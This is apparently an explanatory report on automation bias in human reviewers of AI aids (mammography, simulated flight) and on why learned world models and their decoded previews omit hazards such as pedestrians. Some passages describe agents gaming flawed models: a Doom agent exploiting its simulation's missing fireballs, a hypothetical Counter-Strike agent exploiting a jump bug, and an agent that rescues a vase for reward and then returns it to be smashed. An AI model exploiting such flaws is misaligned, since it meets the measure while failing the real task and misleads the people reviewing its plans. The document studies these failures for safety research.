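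But the aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The aided group got about 11 more right on the 88 events with correct prompts, about 2 fewer on the unannounced events, and about 4 fewer on the events with wrong instructions.

Each silent failure lowered the aided group's performance about three times as much as each correct prompt raised it. Leaving aside the wrong instructions, and if people's habits stayed the same, such an aid would be worth having if it announced at least three-quarters of events. This assumes that all events matter equally, as they did in the experiment. On a road, one missed pedestrian could outweigh many correct prompts about parked cars.

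Students who reported feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). This feeling seems to have mattered more than any belief that the aid was infallible, which does not explain the misses. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94. The aid did not seem to free up their attention, since they were no better with the joystick than the unaided students and found the experiment just as difficult.

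### Cancers with no mark

Breast screening offers a more realistic test because researchers can choose old X-rays from women whose diagnoses are known. Software marks suspicious areas, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. An unmarked X-ray resembles an empty preview, except that the reader can still search the original image.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 60 cases to 20 readers who could see the software's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately included 20 that the software had failed to mark correctly. The readers recalled so few of these that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. The table shows how often each group made the right decision:

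| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The biggest difference is for unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray, and four of those were unmarked. If these six are excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33 per cent with the software and 54 per cent without it.

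The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which makes the comparison less certain. The readers with the software recalled fewer women in every category, including women whose cancers it had marked correctly, so they may have been less inclined to recall women even without it. That could explain part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, since the gap for correctly marked cancers was only 9 points and not statistically significant.

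The readers also had good reason to trust an unmarked X-ray. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial of the same software, which put an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false. An X-ray with no marks was therefore unusual and reassuring. In the earlier trial's sets of cases, between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4 of the unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody had told the readers that the proportion was 1 in 3 in the new set.

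The software was much less reliable on these cases than in the earlier trial, but many of the participants didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

The problem persists with modern AI. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The AI failed to highlight 14 cancers, and the median proportion of these that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

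The round with AI always came second. Remembering the cases should have helped the readers, so memory can't easily explain the fall. But by the second round they may have become less willing to call any woman back. That would also help explain why they correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, 39 per cent against 21 per cent in the first round. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers acknowledge the readers had limited experience of using AI and the study covered only one company's product.

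As in the flight simulator, AI can help radiologists overall even if they do worse on the cases it misses. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* notes that *Radiology* published the full paper by Taib and colleagues and, a week later, a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Both results can be true because AI usually marks the cancer correctly, whereas Taib and colleagues chose an unusually large number of cases in which it did not.

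### Looking is not the same as checking

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers looked at slightly fewer points per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, though readers must have spent some of the extra time examining the marks.

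Marks can also draw attention away from unmarked areas. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, so searching this way was efficient when the marks were good, but it would be a poor way to find a cancer in an unmarked area. The effect may depend on the task, because *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study of chest X-rays, found that readers took longer with marks on the screen and that their gaze did not change in the same way.

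Taib's readers changed how often they moved their eyes by only about 6 per cent, which seems too small to explain why they caught little more than half as many cancers. That figure is an average, though, so in a few cases a reader may never have looked at the right spot. Alberdi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that readers sometimes saw an abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. If so, they were using the software to judge abnormalities, although its makers had designed it only to help find them.

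A driver could likewise notice a shape beside a parked van and dismiss it because the screen showed nothing there. A camera that monitors the driver's eyes could not detect that mistake, though it would have detected that the Tempe operator was looking down. Watching the road is necessary for an independent check but doesn't guarantee one.

### Training, instructions and warnings

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies at once on 144 students, using the same simulator and a similar aid. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group was told that they had to. A third group was also told to check, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

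None of these measures reduced omission errors. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their training. Explaining automation bias did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of six in the group with ordinary training to 2.59. Orders to verify and the on-screen prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error.

The prompt could not help with omissions because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. A rule that a reviewer must confirm every object on a car's screen has the same limitation, since the reviewer could follow it perfectly and never look for an object missing from the screen. It is less clear why explaining automation bias to students did not help, because the explanation told them to keep watching the instruments even when the aid was silent.

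Laboratory studies in which students searched mammograms found a similar split. A mild warning that the software could mislead them had no measurable effect. A blunt instruction to ignore the software's marks reduced the number of cancers they missed when a mark was in the wrong place, but made no clear difference when there was no mark. That benefit disappeared when only one image in ten contained a cancer. Real hazards are usually much rarer than that, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

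Telling people how accurate the aid is can also backfire. The University of Warwick's *AI overreliance results in less accurate cancer diagnosis* reports that people who knew the AI's accuracy were worse at identifying cancer and raised more false alarms than people who didn't know it. Displaying the aid's accuracy is therefore not a dependable way to make reviewers more careful.

### A second person

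The pairs in Skitka's experiment missed as many events as the students who worked alone. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events (1.85 out of six) and did so independently, together they would miss only about 10 per cent. One reason the second student didn't measurably help may be that people put in less effort when they share a task. The students acting as co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which must have kept their eyes off the gauges much of the time. That seems a fair imitation of a real co-pilot's other duties, but a second person with nothing else to do might have been more useful.

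A second person may do better when their main job is to review someone else's judgement. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with X-rays from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or an AI system read each case first, and a radiologist acting as second reader could then accept, remove or add marks. The odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. The second readers evidently did not defer to the AI, but final accuracy was still somewhat lower when the AI read first.

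A second reviewer of a plan preview helps only if they can also see something other than the preview. The second employee in Uber's earlier test cars, for example, could see out through the windscreen.

### Searching before seeing the marks

If a reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the aid's output, the output can't have caused them to skip the search. Alberdi's readers had instructions to examine the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, but they still missed most of the unmarked cancers. Since they knew the marks were coming, they may have searched less carefully the first time, or changed their minds after seeing them.

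Pesapane and colleagues found that having radiologists give their own rating before seeing the AI's made almost no difference by itself to how often they followed wrong AI ratings. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes, they had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's risk ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they went along with the wrong ones in 36.1 per cent of cases. When they gave their own rating first, they changed it to match the wrong one in 33.9 per cent. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures, but the readings with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had had the most practice.

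In the student experiments, seeing the marks only after a first search reduced missed cancers overall. Most of the improvement came from images with a mark in the wrong place, and there was again no clear benefit for cancers with no mark. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a stricter version, in which the software reveals a mark only after the user clicks on that part of the image. This makes people search for themselves, but if they don't suspect an area, they won't click on it and won't see its mark.

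Searching the scene before looking at the display also takes time and requires a view of the scene other than the preview. A remote operator could list the people visible in a camera image before the objects the car has detected are marked on it, and software could then point out any differences. A driver at 30 mph doesn't have time to do this, and someone who sees only the preview has no separate image to check.

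### Planted failures

Another idea is to remove a known hazard from the display now and then, see whether the reviewer notices, and tell them the result. This would give people experience of an empty display that is wrong, which a reliable system hardly ever provides. Neither Skitka nor Alberdi tested this remedy, but their experiments suggest that failures alone are not enough. Alberdi's readers worked through 20 cases in which the software had failed to mark the cancer properly, and many ended with the same or a better opinion of it, because nobody told them which cases it had got wrong.

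Feedback would therefore be essential. There is some evidence that it can work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people missed fewer rare targets after plausible but false feedback about their own mistakes. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, and reviewers might stop trusting the display altogether if planted failures were common. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students got feedback after every image, and one group stopped relying on a green cue that was right nine times out of ten. For driving on public roads, the test would have to use recordings or a simulator, because hiding a real pedestrian from a supervising driver would create the danger the test was supposed to prevent.

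An organisation can also test the aid instead of the reviewer. Hall quotes an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly check its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. A car fleet operator could similarly measure how often its software misses pedestrians in low sun and make the cars slow down in those conditions, without waiting for a passenger to suspect that an empty screen is wrong.

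## What learned world models leave out of their predictions

A fleet operator can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians because someone designed the detector to report them. No one specifies in this way which details a learned world model should keep, so that depends on its *training objective*, a formula that turns the model's mistakes during training into a single number, the *loss*. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so the model may well omit a detail if doing so doesn't raise the loss.

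Some world models learn to reconstruct the camera image, some to predict only rewards and good moves, and some to predict their own summaries of images. Each kind can, for a different reason, leave a pedestrian out of its predictions even when she is in full view of the camera, unlike the child behind the van.

### Models that redraw the image

Dreamer is a series of AI agents that practise inside a learned world model instead of the real environment. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, which handled over 150 tasks with the same settings. Its encoder compresses each image *x* into a code *z*, and a second network keeps a memory *h* of earlier codes and actions. The main part of the loss is

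−ln *p*(*x* | *z*, *h*) − ln *p*(*r* | *z*, *h*) − ln *p*(*c* | *z*, *h*)

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to the image it actually received. The second and third terms work the same way for the reward *r* and for whether the episode continues, *c*. Other terms penalise the gap between the code the model predicted and the code it formed after receiving the image. One of these also pushes the codes to be easy to predict.

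For an image, the first term amounts to a squared error summed over the pixels. A pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 20 tall covers 160 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, or 0.24 per cent. Suppose her clothes differ from the road behind her by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A model that predicts road in her place and gets everything else right has an average squared error of 0.00022. A model that includes her but gets every pixel wrong by 0.015, a barely visible difference, has the same error. If pedestrians like her appear in only one training image in a thousand, leaving them all out adds no more to the average error over the training set than getting every pixel wrong by 0.0005.

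Okada and Taniguchi (2020) call this problem *object vanishing* in *Dreaming*. They show five simulated robot tasks in which the original Dreamer failed to redraw small or thin objects in the right place, even though the robot needed them. Their version, which removes the part that redraws images and instead trains the model to match each code to the right image, scored better than Dreamer on all five tasks.

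Hafner and colleagues note that single pixels can matter in some games, while complex 3D scenes are full of detail that is useless for control, and they report that the third version of Dreamer copes with both. The reward and continuation terms in training can also make the model represent a small object. If the training data include collisions with pedestrians that end the episode, the model has to represent pedestrians to predict those endings. But task rewards cannot have this effect while an agent explores without a task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares Dreamer with two newer variants in a set-up that begins with such a phase, during which a penalty for collisions would not make the world model represent the pedestrian.

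Irrelevant detail can also crowd out what matters. In *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024), Dreamer failed on every task when the images contained visual distractions, because it used up its limited code redrawing them. A version that redrew only the relevant parts did much better, and on one task it beat a Dreamer trained without the distractions. But someone has to specify beforehand which parts are relevant, so the model again depends on the designer's list of labels.

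*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example. Its model accurately reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of one video game, but in a racing game it left out road tiles that mattered for driving.

### Models that predict only rewards and moves

MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind, does not redraw anything. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to imagine several steps ahead and predict three things at each step: the immediate reward, the *value*, meaning the total reward still to come, and the *policy*, meaning how likely each move is to be chosen. In simple form, its loss is

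Σ (reward error + value error + policy error)

added up over the imagined steps, plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. MuZero matched the best existing program at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that its internal state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the original image.

The pedestrian's size in the image no longer matters. If hitting her carries a heavy penalty and the training data include such penalties, omitting her raises the model's loss even if she is only a few pixels tall. If she never affects the score, the model can leave her out however large she is.

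Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such a model can ignore. Let π be a policy and *v* a function that gives each state a value. The *Bellman operator* adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state:

*T*<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′)]

Here *A* is the action that the policy picks in state *s*, *S*′ is the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every policy and function in the set.

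Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone is standing at the next bus stop, and the only value function in use gives the street a value of 10 whether or not anyone is there. Leaving aside rewards and discounting, the expected value is 10 whatever the chance, so a model in which the bus stop is always empty is value equivalent to the true environment. If a second value function is added that gives 4 to the street with a person and 10 to the empty street, the true expected value under that function is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2. The model still gives 10, so it is no longer value equivalent.

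Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only narrow the range of equivalent models, until only the true one is left, but this can take many functions. For example, describing a toy world with 100 states and 4 actions takes 39,600 independent numbers. By their bound, matching ten independent value functions for every policy can still leave up to 36,000 of those numbers undetermined.

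They consider this freedom an advantage. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than models of the same size trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were very small. A model that leaves a bus stop empty may therefore be adequate for driving, but a preview drawn from it would be wrong about the street. If the score doesn't count some kind of harm, the model can leave that out too.

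The equivalence also holds only for the policies in the set. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's model predicts values less accurately for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take while collecting its training data. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the car did something unusual would therefore get one of the model's less reliable predictions.

### Models that predict features

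Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, they hid patches of each video. An encoder *E* turned the visible part *x* into *features*, which are numbers that summarise its content, and a predictor *P* estimated the features of the hidden patches. The loss is

‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖<sub>1</sub>

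where *y* is the complete video, Δ marks the hidden patches, and the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. The target comes from *Ē*, a slowly updated copy of the same encoder.

If the encoder ignores a detail, that detail is missing from both the prediction and the target, so the loss doesn't penalize the omission. Even an encoder that produced the same features for every video could bring the loss to zero. Computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder helps prevent that collapse, but it doesn't guarantee that the features will represent any particular object.

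Assran and colleagues want the model to capture what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore what is not, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The 2026 survey *World Models* describes such models as learning what is "predictable and relevant", but this loss does not measure relevance to a driver. The moment a pedestrian steps off the kerb matters to a driver but often isn't predictable, unlike her steady walk along the pavement.

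She makes up a larger share of this loss than of a pixel loss. The version for robots divides a 256 by 256 image into 256 patches, and she would overlap two to six of them, or 0.8 to 2.3 per cent. This count doesn't measure how much she changes the features of those patches. V-JEPA 2's features work well for recognising actions and objects, which shows that they keep a lot about the main subject of a video, but this is weaker evidence that they keep much about small figures in the background.

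Assran and colleagues adapted the model for planning by freezing its encoder and training a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor predicts the features of the next frame after a given action, and the planner compares them with the features of a goal image. Because the encoder is frozen, training the predictor cannot recover details that the encoder has dropped.

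In one laboratory, a robot planning with V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 8 out of 10 trials, and did the same with a box in 5 out of 10. A planner that used Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, never succeeded at either task. It also took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. The Cosmos planner could try only a tenth as many candidate actions at each stage of the search, so the result reflects the time needed to generate video as well as the video's accuracy.

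### What lost detail does to an agent

By 2024 there was good evidence that small omissions in a world model's predictions can harm an agent's decisions. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, a world model that generates each future image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The paper compared DIAMOND with IRIS, an earlier model that compresses each image into a short series of symbols.

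In the Atari game *Asterix*, the player collects rewards and avoids enemies. The world model IRIS generated frames in which an enemy became a reward, then an enemy again, then a reward. The error covered only a few pixels, but an agent practising in that model would sometimes learn to run towards enemies. DIAMOND, another world model, kept the objects consistent, and its agent scored about 3,700 points, compared with about 850 for the agent trained in IRIS. In *Road Runner*, where IRIS drew the rewards on the road inconsistently, DIAMOND's agent scored about 20,700 and IRIS's about 9,600.

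Both models drew images at the same resolution, and DIAMOND used less computation per frame. Since the two agents were otherwise similar, Alonso and colleagues attribute the improvement to the world model. But visual detail can't fully explain the scores, because IRIS did much better in some other games, such as *Demon Attack* and *Battle Zone*. Alonso and colleagues suggest that a distant pedestrian or traffic light could be a similarly important detail for a self-driving car, but they did not test this.

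Some researchers have since scaled up models that generate images, and Google DeepMind now tests robot software inside generated video. Others have moved further from pixels with models such as V-JEPA 2 and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), a version of Dreamer that predicts its own internal representation instead of redrawing the image.

### Why a decoded picture looks complete

A *decoder* is a network that turns features into a viewable image. After the V-JEPA 2-AC world model was finished, Assran and colleagues trained a decoder to reproduce video frames from their features with the smallest possible squared error. They then applied it to the features that the world model predicted.

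The best possible decoder of this kind outputs the average of all the images that could have produced the code it receives:

*D*(*z*) = E[*x* | *z*]

Suppose the code does not record whether a pedestrian is at a certain spot, and that a pedestrian was there in 1 per cent of the training images with that code. If the road has a brightness of 0.5 and the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.2, the decoder gives the spot a brightness of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.497. Because the decoder fills in what is typical, the spot looks like ordinary road on the screen, and nothing in the picture marks it as a guess.

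Averages can look blurred when the possible outcomes are more evenly balanced. In *Boxing*, another Atari game, DIAMOND could not predict the opponent's movements. When it generated each image in a single step, the opponent appeared as a blur of several possible positions. With more steps, the image was sharp but showed only one of those positions, so it lost the blur that had usefully signaled uncertainty. In the pedestrian example, a generator that picks one possible image would draw a sharp, empty road 99 times out of 100.

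Some systems generate views that no camera has recorded. Alonso and colleagues also trained DIAMOND on the shooting game *Counter-Strike*. To save computation, the world model worked with images of 56 by 30 pixels, and a second network enlarged them to 280 by 150. The enlarged images have 25 times as many pixels, but the second network bases the extra detail on what such scenes usually look like. A preview made this way could show sharp paving stones where the world model produced only a grey smear.

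The *Counter-Strike* model also had a short memory. When the player walked up to a wall or otherwise lost sight of the surroundings, the model could generate a different weapon or part of the map. If a pedestrian walked behind a van, a driving model with the same weakness could generate a plausible pavement without her.

A decoded picture can also mislead by leaving out something that the features contain, if the decoder is too weak to draw it. Assran and colleagues attribute part of the background blur in their images to their decoder. They deliberately kept it simple to make its pictures more useful for studying the world model. The pictures did reveal one error, in which the model predicted that a cup would end up slightly lower than it did.

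An engineer could test whether the features include a pedestrian by giving the encoder two images that differ only in whether the pedestrian is there, and measuring how much the features change. The engineer could also train a small classifier to detect pedestrians from the features alone. Both tests are more direct than looking at a decoded picture, but they cover only the objects that someone thought to test.

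### Plans that work only inside the model

Planners tend to pick actions whose value the model overestimates, and an agent that practises for long enough inside a learned model can find errors that it couldn't exploit in a real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned simulation of the video game *Doom*. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and sometimes made fireballs disappear as they formed, but this didn't work in the real game.

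They then varied how much randomness the simulation used when it chose the next moment, a setting called the *temperature*. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | In the learned simulation | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

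The agent scored almost perfectly in the simulation, but in the real game it did no better than an agent that moved at random, which survived for 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the simulation always followed its most likely future. A preview of the agent's plan would have shown the player in no danger, because the hazard was missing from the model.

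The disappearing fireballs would have been easier for a reviewer to catch, like the pedestrian who flickered in and out of Apollo's plan.

More randomness made the simulation harder to exploit. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the simulation, even though the model could not keep track of the number of monsters. A model can therefore be wrong about visible details and still be useful for training. With too much randomness, the agent's average score fell again.

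*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". Newer models have errors that an agent could exploit in the same way. DIAMOND's *Counter-Strike* model wrongly lets a player jump again in mid-air, because players in the training data rarely tried it. Nobody trained an agent inside that model, but one trained there might well learn to climb over walls by jumping repeatedly. The preview of its plan would show a smooth route to the other side.

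One precaution is to keep the planner close to situations in the model's training data. Assran and colleagues limited each robot movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in that data. The limit exposes the planner to fewer of the model's errors, but a short movement can still knock over a glass that the model's features don't represent.

### How closely generated video matches real outcomes

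The most thorough comparison is in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025). The team adapted the video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record as the arms moved. It then compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's control software, on tasks such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag. People watched each eight-second generated video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

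The generated videos ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also tested how one version coped with changes to the scene: a coloured cloth on the table, small or large soft toys placed as distractions, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. When two conditions were ranked in the wrong order, their real success rates were usually close. The largest such difference in real success rates for each condition averaged 6 percentage points.

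These figures are encouraging for developers choosing between versions of their software. They are less informative for a reviewer with one plan to approve, because the predicted and actual success rates can match even when individual predictions are wrong. Suppose a robot succeeds in trials 1 to 7 of ten, and the video model predicts success in trials 4 to 10. Both success rates are 70 per cent, but the model predicts only four of the trials correctly.

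The videos did predict some failures. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot went for a banana, a more familiar object. The team also used image-editing software to add hazards to scenes. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

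The hazards in these tests had been edited into the starting image. The tests show that a video model can reveal a bad plan when it represents the hazard, as a consequence preview is supposed to do, but not how often the model would lose a hazard that nobody had pointed out. The editing software changed only the overhead camera's image, and another version of Veo generated the other three views from it, filling in surfaces that the overhead camera could not see.

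Results for unfamiliar objects were also less clear. The team tested five objects that were new to the robot's control software, including a toy elephant and a blue teacup. Every version of the software did badly with them, so it was hard to tell whether the videos ranked the versions correctly. The objects may not have been new to Veo, which had learned from a huge collection of videos and images, so the test may not show how well the world model handles objects it has rarely seen.

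Contact with small objects was difficult too. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. An extra object like this, or a phantom obstacle on a car's screen, is easier to notice than a missing one. The team expects more varied training data to reduce such errors, and lists consistent videos of a minute or longer as a future goal.

V-JEPA 2-AC has a different weakness, which depends on where the camera is. The robot's base is often out of view, so the model must infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are. Assran and colleagues had the robot make random movements of about 5 centimetres and used the model to infer each movement from the images before and after it. The average error was about 1.6 centimetres, mostly because the inferred directions were rotated by an angle that changed steadily with the camera's position. They had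 tried several positions by hand before choosing one that worked well. A preview from a badly placed camera could show the arm passing beside a cup that it was about to hit.

Streets are harder to predict than tabletops, partly because other people move around in them. Assran and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2 could predict people's actions in cooking videos. Its five best guesses about what the person would do one second later included the right action about 40 per cent of the time, averaged over the types of action. The previous best result was about 28 per cent. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

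The Gemini Robotics Team cites GAIA-3, a world model from the British driving company Wayve, as a related use of edited scenes to test the safety of driving software. Agreement measured on robot arms cannot establish how reliable such a model is on a road. For a plan preview, the most useful figure would be how often a pedestrian visible at the start of a real recording still appears in roughly the right place a few seconds into the generated one. Developers would need to report this figure separately for small, distant and partly hidden people, because an average over whole images would hide those failures, as the training loss does.

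## Side effects that the predicted consequences never show

A plan can cause damage that its predicted result leaves out. A *side effect* is a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its goal. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A preview of its route would have shown an ordinary cleaning run.

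### Damage the model predicts and damage it cannot

Suppose a robot's only goal is to push a box across a room, and the shortest route knocks over a vase.

Suppose a robot plans to move a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. If the robot's world model includes the vase, the preview can show it breaking, and a reviewer can reject the plan. If the model tracks only the box and the walls, it correctly predicts that the box will end up on the far side of the room, but it makes the same prediction whether or not the vase is there. Scratches on the floor are even harder to include, because the model would need to record the condition of every patch of floor.

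In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) add an intermediate case, in which the model can describe a side effect but wrongly treats it as impossible. The preview would then show the vase still standing after the box hits it, which a reviewer might notice. They also point out that learned models could make side effects either more or less of a problem. People who didn't build the model know less about what it covers, so they are more likely to leave things out of the goal. But a model with a large vocabulary may represent damage that nobody thought to mention.

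### Penalising lost options

Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so researchers have looked for a general penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise the loss of options. Once the vase is broken, the robot can never return to a situation in which it is intact. Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the current state *s<sub>t</sub>* with a baseline state *s′<sub>t</sub>*, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

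*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′<sub>t</sub>*; *s*) − *R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*; *s*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *s* in the model, and |*S*| is the number of states. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if the robot can get from *x* to *y* and 0 if it can't. The planner subtracts a multiple of *d* from the reward for the task.

Suppose the box can be in ten positions and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 20 states. (This ignores the robot's position and assumes the robot could break the vase at any time.) If the robot does nothing, all 20 states remain reachable. Breaking the vase makes ten of them unreachable, so the penalty is 10/20. A model without the vase has ten states, and all ten are still reachable after the vase breaks, so the penalty is zero.

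| Outcome | Penalty with the vase in the model | Penalty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Box across the room, vase intact | 0 | 0 |
| Box across the room, vase broken | 0.5 | 0 |
| Box stuck in a corner, vase intact | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the example of the box and the corner in a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of safety tests. An agent without a penalty took the shortest route to its goal and pushed the box permanently into a corner. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the baseline state was still reachable, failed because pushing the box in either direction made that state unreachable.

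The choice of baseline also affects what the agent does. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. When they used a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put it back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

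### Whether random goals catch effects that nobody named

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)

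Here *R* is the reward for the task, *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect under extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two extra goals are a box by the window and an intact vase, with values of 8 and 10 after doing nothing. A push that breaks the vase leaves the first value at 8 and reduces the second to 0. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the penalty is 0.67 × 10/18, or about 0.37.

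Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random rather than choosing goals about vases, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. They attribute this to damage, which tends to interfere with many goals at once. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five of their grid worlds, compared with three for an earlier version of relative reachability and two for an ordinary learning agent. They expected relative reachability to do as well if it used the same baseline and way of measuring change.

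These results suggest that a designer doesn't have to anticipate each kind of damage. In the 20-state room, for example, a random goal gives each state a random value, so the most valuable state is equally likely to have an intact vase or a broken one. If the time needed to reach a state doesn't matter, breaking the vase reduces what the robot can achieve for about half of all random goals. With five random goals, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is affected.

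In the ten-state model, though, a random goal can only assign values to positions of the box, so the penalty is the same whether or not the vase breaks, even with a million goals. Random goals can detect effects that nobody named in the objective, but only if the state description includes them. Saisubramanian and colleagues note the same limitation in their review. A partial exception is damage that affects something the model tracks. If broken pottery jammed its wheels, a robot that learned from experience might find the box harder to move afterwards, but scratches on the floor would not have this effect.

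The grid-world experiments could not reveal this weakness. Most of Turner's agents planned with perfect models, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

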